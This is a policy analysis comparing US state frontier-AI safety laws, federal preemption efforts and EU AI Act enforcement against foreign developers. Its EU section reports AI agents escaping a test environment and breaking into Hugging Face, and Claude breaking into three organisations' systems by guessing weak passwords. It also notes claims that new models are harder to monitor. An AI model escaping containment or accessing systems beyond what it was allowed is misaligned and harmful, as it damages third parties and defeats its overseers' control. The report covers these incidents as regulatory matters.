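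Lawmakers in both states had proposed higher fines. The Assembly analysis shows that California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was before the legislature. New York's original ceilings were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the final penalties "modest" and reports that Governor Kathy Hochul pushed hard to lower them. Fines for several violations would add up, but a developer that cared only about the fine could treat it as a cost of doing business.

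SB 53 has more force because it turns a company's promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with the framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

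The attorney general first has to learn of a broken promise, most likely from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

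This protection is strong for the people it covers, but lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity. New York may depend on reports from employees in California, where most of the safety staff work.

Liability for harm is another reason to take the documents seriously. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place. If a model injured someone, the victim's lawyers could use the developer's published framework to argue that it knew of the danger and failed to take its own precautions. Damages for a serious accident could far exceed $1 million. Shareholders of a publicly listed developer could also sue over a false safety statement. These suits are possibilities that do not rest on decided cases, and a cautious company may respond to the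 risk by promising less.

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 had taken effect by December 2026, so only its legal duties could have changed a developer's conduct by then. Its preamble states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. For those companies, the law mainly makes it harder to abandon what they were doing voluntarily. It puts more pressure on a developer that had published little before. The Illinois audit requirement is a better example of leverage, because developers had kept audits out of other states' laws.

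### What the states could not pass

The California legislature approved SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have forbidden developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model fully, and operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

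CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Newsom's stated objection was instead that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of SB 1047's thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. Cost and industry opposition probably explain his change of position better than scope does.

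Later bills were much lighter, and none of those CSIS examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes a shutdown requirement. California lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement from RAISE. Anthropic supported SB 53. CSIS concludes that strict bills failed, while moderate bills modelled on what companies already did became law.

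Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence in some injury suits. Such a defence gives companies a reason to accept outside checks, but a lenient certifier could protect a careless developer. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It addresses a problem for Illinois, which from 2028 will need auditors who understand frontier models and are independent of the few companies that build them.

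### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that favours local companies over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats them alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

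The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs raised in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court let the ban stand, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects outside the state. The justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, so challengers can still invoke *Pike*.

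SB 53 looks fairly safe under these decisions. It treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, and writing reports costs a frontier developer little. Illinois's audits cost more, but they serve the same purpose of protecting residents from a disaster that could start anywhere. A developer would have a better case if states imposed conflicting requirements, such as two incompatible designs for the same model. A state order to stop a training run in another state would also be more vulnerable, since it would directly control conduct there. None of the three laws does either of these things.

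### Pressure from Washington

Congress can remove most of this uncertainty through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The technology industry's first big attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters attached to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

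President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge those laws. The task force can argue, among other things, that they burden interstate commerce. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

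A president cannot repeal a state law, and an executive order to sue states over their AI laws does not guarantee that the suits will succeed. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the act was the first major state AI law to pass after the order. Illinois followed seven months later.

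The administration had more success with other states. Much like SB 53, Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it could not be fixed. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

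Colorado's 2024 AI Act, passed before the executive order, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as unfair treatment by software that screens job applicants. The order named the act as a problem, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

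The lawsuits may not have been the main reason. Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed its start. But the suits made the act harder to keep, and Colorado gave up much of it without losing a case. The act also regulated many ordinary businesses that use AI, so it had more opponents in the state than a law covering a handful of developers would have.

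On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Such a statement gives the agency's view of the law, which courts do not have to accept. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By late November neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling that settled the matter.

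### One rule or a floor

Companies that want a single national rule have a reasonable argument, because they sell the same service everywhere and each new state law can add another definition or deadline. Broadband Breakfast cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and may lead some services to withdraw from certain states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

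CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on its assumption that state laws slow adoption. The argument is also weak for the frontier laws, because their fullest duties exclude small businesses and their texts are so alike that a developer could meet most of the requirements by using one set of documents and following the shortest deadline. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes an emerging patchwork, which could grow if more states add duties as Illinois did.

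The states reply that they acted because Congress did not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. Fiefia argues that states can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a large concession, because the frontier laws address those same risks. His position makes most sense if states fill the gap only until a federal law exists.

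In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created national safety duties and blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would leave the country worse off.

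On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws such as fraud laws. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets.

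In exchange, Congress would take on much of what the states do, with stronger enforcement. Large developers would undergo yearly audits, and the penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could help enforce the act. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after safeguards. Illinois does not require its auditors to make that judgment.

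No state has anything like the Commerce Secretary's emergency power under the act to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the federal courts. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The power would be broader than the June letter to Anthropic and have much better safeguards.

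On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause on state laws to "floor" preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on and that she might go ahead without him. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Trahan can reintroduce it when her party controls the House.

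A federal floor would leave Illinois free to demand more than Congress does, but it would give companies little of the uniformity they want. It would also start arguments over which law is stricter. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than a 72-hour one, but one audit rule can be stricter than another about the auditor's independence and looser about what the auditor examines. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and companies would have good reason to take that question to court.

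A ceiling would be simpler, and it could be worth accepting if the federal duties were strong and officials enforced them. But if a later administration stopped enforcing them, states would have only whatever powers the act gave their attorneys general. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Meanwhile, RAISE and the first duties under SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

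## What can the European Union require of developers based elsewhere?

Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union must document it, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their most serious risks and report incidents. These duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, enforces them through its AI Office. The Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026, and by early December it had only asked questions.

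### How the Act reaches a foreign company

Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. A developer therefore takes on the duties by choosing to offer its model in Europe, and Anthropic in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral AI in Paris. The Act covers unreleased models much less extensively.

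The Act also covers a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe if people there use the output of its AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. Lawmakers did not extend that clause to models.

Before offering a model in the Union, a foreign developer must appoint in writing an authorised representative based there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up its documentation and met its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

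This gives the Commission a contact, but few assets to seize. American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign regulators, so a developer with no property in Europe could leave a fine unpaid if it was willing to give up its European customers. The large American developers have European subsidiaries and want to keep selling in Europe, but the Commission would have more trouble with a company that earns almost nothing there, such as a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights for free.

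### Duties on general-purpose models

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of freely licensed models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

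Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is tied to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission's list of such risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

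Most models enter this class because a model is presumed to belong to it if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. This power partly answers the objection that efficient models fall below a compute threshold, but the Commission can use it only after someone has noticed the model.

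Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from attack, and assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

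The EU's duty to mitigate goes further than the American state laws, which hold developers to thresholds they set themselves. The Commission can find that a developer did too little even if it followed its own policy.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it releases the model in Europe.

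Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not release it from any duty in the Act. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European technical standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). Meta therefore has to design its own way of complying and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. SpaceXAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright under Article 53. Signing the Code does not prove compliance, because the Act grants a legal presumption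 of compliance only to companies that follow the European standards.

Signing the Code brings some practical benefits. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office promised to work closely in the first year with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta has faced no visible consequences so far for refusing to sign.

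The signatures are weak evidence of European leverage, since most of the large developers already had safety frameworks. Reporting to the AI Office was newer, and companies would be less likely to do it voluntarily.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office usually begins with informal meetings with a provider about its practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its formal powers start with Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information. In each request, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to send, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

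If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

Article 93 then lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties, to put safeguards in place, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This could become the most useful of the powers, because it creates an obligation without a long dispute over fault.

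Article 93 is unevenly worded, though. In the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official version, the compliance clause names Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can demand safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask for a model's removal on less evidence than it needs to ask for a better safeguard, although the Commission must show that either step is "necessary and appropriate". A provider fighting a withdrawal would surely raise this discrepancy in court.

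The Commission can enforce its "requests" with fines. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds that include breaking the Act, failing to answer a request for information, and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

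For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

A €600 million fine is around 200 times the highest penalty in New York or Illinois. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover, it is less severe for a fast-growing company. If the developer has since doubled its sales, €600 million is 1.5% of its current annual turnover.

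Losing the market could cost much more than the fine. Suppose the same developer makes a fifth of its sales in the Union, or €4 billion a year. The maximum fine equals about 55 days of those sales, so a withdrawal of all its models would cost more than the fine after two months. A withdrawal would also take the models away from every European business that uses them, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

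The 2026 amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay concerned a different set of duties and did not postpone these powers. The Commission can also use older laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after sexualised images made with xAI's Grok appeared there.

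### The record since August 2026

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the Union. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

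One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models, about how they secure their models, whether they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies were probably easier to target, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

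Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the AI Office's attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner had given Claude real internet access, and the attacks used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords.

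Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November, it sent both companies a further list of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

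The Commission may soon go further and open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected this to happen in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research before release covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

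No published decision from these four months orders a provider to change, restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission has not fined any provider under these rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic handed over information that they had not offered at first, which is a small sign of leverage. The Commission moved slowly compared with the Commerce Department in June, and was still weighing formal proceedings almost five months after the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers in July and its procedure gives companies a chance to respond.

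### What the AI Office can check for itself

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the Union's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong enforcement, thinks the office needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new staff joined the compliance and safety teams, the two teams together would have only 110 people.

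The AI Office gets some help from outside. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can request information and formally warn the office about a systemic risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing and advertised a contract for technical help that includes safety evaluations of AI agents. Employees can use its whistleblower channel, and businesses that build on a model can file complaints about the provider.

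These arrangements still leave the AI Office dependent on what developers tell it. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

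Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model directly, but there is no public record that it has done so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic voluntarily offered the Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos before the Commission could compel it.

Testers with access to a finished model can find out whether it helps with a cyberattack, but they cannot easily tell how much compute went into it or whether the developer ran every test it described. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups asked the Union to develop ways of checking developers' claims about both, because the strictest duties it imposes depend on what providers declare about themselves.

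### Early enforcement or dialogue

Before August, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks but should not wait for a visible disaster before examining biological risks or loss of control. The later open letter asked for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

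In its published guidance, the European Commission calls compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It also told providers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue and might intensify.

The Commission has good reasons to prefer dialogue. The people who know a frontier model best work for its developer, and they may explain more in a meeting than in a letter written by their lawyers. Dialogue also suits an office with a few dozen enforcement staff. A fine needs evidence that will stand up in court, and if the Commission lost its first case over the research exemption, other developers would have less reason to fear the next one. Officials also have a political reason for caution, because the Trump administration already accuses the Union of singling out American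 companies.

But a dialogue works only if the developers have the facts and want to share them. Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon suggest that the developers lacked some facts about their own agents, and more meetings would not supply those. Developers may also grow less cooperative if they think the Commission will never use its stronger powers.

The Commission has options between friendly meetings and a €600 million fine. It could start by evaluating a few of the most capable models, which would give it evidence without having to prove that anyone broke the law. If it found a serious risk, it could then seek binding commitments. The missing training-data summaries would make an easier first case for a fine because the breach is obvious, but such a fine would do little about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

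## Do developers apply European rules worldwide?

The Commission can fine developers only over models they offer in the Union. European rules may still change what developers do elsewhere, if they find it easier to follow those rules in every market. The law professor Anu Bradford named this influence in *The Brussels Effect* in 2012 and argued that it let the Union shape business practice in antitrust, privacy, health and environmental protection far beyond its borders. The effect is de facto when companies choose to apply an EU rule to their products outside the Union, and de jure when other governments adopt laws modelled on EU law.

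People often use the phrase more loosely, but Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates these two effects from the Union's direct legal power over foreign companies and from its influence on treaties and technical standards. When OpenAI answers the AI Office's questions about a model it sells in Europe, it is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto effect begins only when OpenAI changes how it treats customers in Texas or Japan because of that law.

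European rules probably do affect how developers handle frontier models worldwide, but the effect is small. Developers can cheaply apply European testing and documentation requirements in every market, but most of the large ones had begun such work before the law required it. When European rules restrict features or the use of data, companies have tended to apply the restrictions only in Europe.

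### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) listed five conditions that must all hold for companies to apply a regulator's rules worldwide. The regulator needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate it and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, and companies must find it impractical to make different products for different markets.

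The Union easily meets the first condition, with about 450 million consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the Union made up at least 15% of the world's AI market. They distinguish the size of the European market, which gives a company a reason to stay, from its share of the company's sales, which affects whether the company will redesign the products it sells elsewhere. They also expect the effect to be stronger in an industry with a few multinational firms, which can all adopt a rule without undercutting one another. Frontier AI is such an industry, at least in the United States.

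Regulatory capacity means expertise and the ability to punish violations. Almada and Radu (2024) thought in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Union clearly had both, since it had hired AI specialists and had decades of experience with product safety law. That assessment now looks generous, because the AI Office is short of enforcement staff and the Commission has yet to fine a model provider. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that without enforcement, companies could ignore a rule even inside the Union, in which case it would not spread abroad either.

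For developers to apply a European rule worldwide, it also has to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But it is not the strictest on every point, so a developer that followed the strictest rule on each point would be following some American ones. The Code of Practice gives a developer two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm, while New York will allow 72 hours. Illinois will require an outside audit every year, while the Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

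The fourth condition is that the rule's target should be inelastic, meaning that it does not readily move to escape regulation. Investors can move their capital to another country when regulation becomes a burden, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The AI Act meets this condition for models sold in Europe, because it applies to them even if the developer trains them elsewhere. The developer also cannot easily reclassify a model, whereas Almada and Radu point out that the maker of a hiring tool can sometimes declare its own product low-risk.

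Bradford thinks the last condition, which she calls non-divisibility, explains the most. It can be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. It can also be technical, when a company cannot separate its service by market, or economic, when two versions cost much more than one. Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, stresses that companies can build separate AI models for Europe and America, but that doing so is considerably more expensive than building a single model that complies everywhere. Whether that is true depends on what a particular rule requires.

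### A forecast from 2022

When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, the AI Act was still a proposal focused on particular uses of AI. It put strict duties on "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and hiring software, but had no special rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung expected multinational companies to follow the EU rules worldwide for some high-risk products, especially the duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity.

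They also thought an indirect effect was likely for some foundation models. Companies building high-risk products would want a base model that made compliance easy, so developers would have a reason to supply one. The effect would be stronger if compliance required "early forking", a change to a basic part of the system early in its development. A developer that had to change how it trained a model from the start would need to run two development processes to make a separate European version, instead of adding a few settings at the end.

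Lawmakers later put duties directly on general-purpose models, so the effect no longer depends on that indirect route. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can check the forecasts about medical devices or hiring software. Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that the United States would pass stricter AI legislation than the Union, and so far Congress has not. However, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was harsher than anything the Commission has tried.

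### Comply everywhere, split or leave

A developer facing a new European rule has to decide whether to stay in the market and, if so, whether to follow the rule elsewhere. Let *v* again be the profit it would lose by leaving, here counted per year, and *k* the cost of meeting the rule in Europe. If it stays, it can maintain a separate European version at an extra cost *s*, or apply the rule worldwide at an extra cost *w*. A company that cares only about money stays if

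*v* > *k* + min(*s*, *w*)

where min(*s*, *w*) is the smaller of the two. It then applies the rule worldwide if *w* is smaller than *s*. The cost *k* makes no difference to this second choice, because the company pays it either way.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe these costs in more detail. The cost of a separate version includes duplicating development and showing other regulators that the second version meets their rules. If a developer applies European rules worldwide instead, its costs include compliance on every sale abroad and lost revenue if customers there prefer the unrestricted product. The net cost of applying the rules worldwide can be negative if customers abroad treat European compliance as a sign of quality and buy more.

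The figures below are invented, in millions of euros a year, for a developer that earns a European profit of 800.

| Invented rule | *k* | *s* | *w* | Cheapest total | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities and document the results | 40 | 150 | 5 | 45 | Stays and applies the rule worldwide |
| Switch off a popular feature | 40 | 10 | 300 | 50 | Stays with a separate European version |
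| Remove a large share of the training data | 40 | 900 | 1,200 | 940 | Withholds the model from Europe |

If the developer's European profit grew beyond €940 million, it would accept the training-data rule too, but it would still train a separate model for Europe rather than change the one it sells elsewhere. A large market can therefore keep a company from leaving without changing what the company does abroad. In a country where the developer earned only €30 million, it would leave rather than meet even the testing rule, unless it already ran those tests for another reason.

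### One model, many products

The testing rule, like a state disclosure law, spreads because the developer sells the same trained model everywhere. If a test shows that the model can help someone plan a cyberattack, that is true in Ohio as well as Belgium. The developer would gain nothing by repeating the test for American customers or writing a second safety framework that described different practices. This is even clearer for security, because someone who steals the model's weights from an American data centre can use them anywhere. A developer therefore cannot meet a duty to protect the weights by guarding only a European copy.

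Limits on features apply to users instead, and a developer usually has a fair idea of which country a user is in, so it can switch off a feature only for European accounts. This is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

The duty to reduce risks could lead to stronger safeguards worldwide or only in Europe, depending on how a developer meets it. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, every customer gets the safer model. But many safeguards are separate filters that run alongside a model, and a developer can set them differently for different customers. Anthropic already does this with Fable and Mythos, and could in principle vary safeguards by region too, so a European order to strengthen a filter would not necessarily protect anyone outside Europe.

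Alex Engler drew a similar distinction in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), which predicted only a limited Brussels effect. He thought LinkedIn would be hard to divide by region because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. A company that builds tools for screening job applicants may make a different model for each region, and would probably follow the European rules only in Europe. He expected websites everywhere to label chatbots as AI systems, because the label costs almost nothing. Engler wrote before the Act covered general-purpose models, but by his reasoning a frontier model is closer to LinkedIn than to a local hiring tool.

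In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) is more doubtful. He argues that AI lacks the network effects that tie people to a social media platform, since customers can replace one model with another fairly easily. He also expects companies to adapt AI applications to each national market. The second argument is good for applications but weaker for the frontier models underneath them, which few companies train. Easy switching matters more, because if European safeguards made a model less useful, customers in Asia could move to a competitor that ignored them. That raises the cost of applying the rule worldwide. A rule that only made developers write longer safety reports would be unlikely to drive customers away.

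The Act mostly prescribes procedures, such as assessing risks and keeping records, and leaves much of the substance to later standards and to the companies. Crum's other objection is that such a law is hard for other governments to copy. But procedures are easier for companies to apply worldwide, because they can follow them without changing their products much. This suggests that the European duties most likely to spread are the least demanding ones.

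The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* partly defends Bradford. It argues that the conditions behind the effect, including the lack of alternative global standards, are still largely in place, and that if the effect fades, over-confident lawmakers will be to blame. For frontier models, though, the rules in California, New York and Illinois now provide an alternative, and most of the leading developers are American companies that have to follow them anyway.

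### Products withheld from Europe

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would not launch Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Siegmann and Anderljung had doubted that this law would do much to change companies' behavior outside the EU, because companies could cheaply behave differently in different places.

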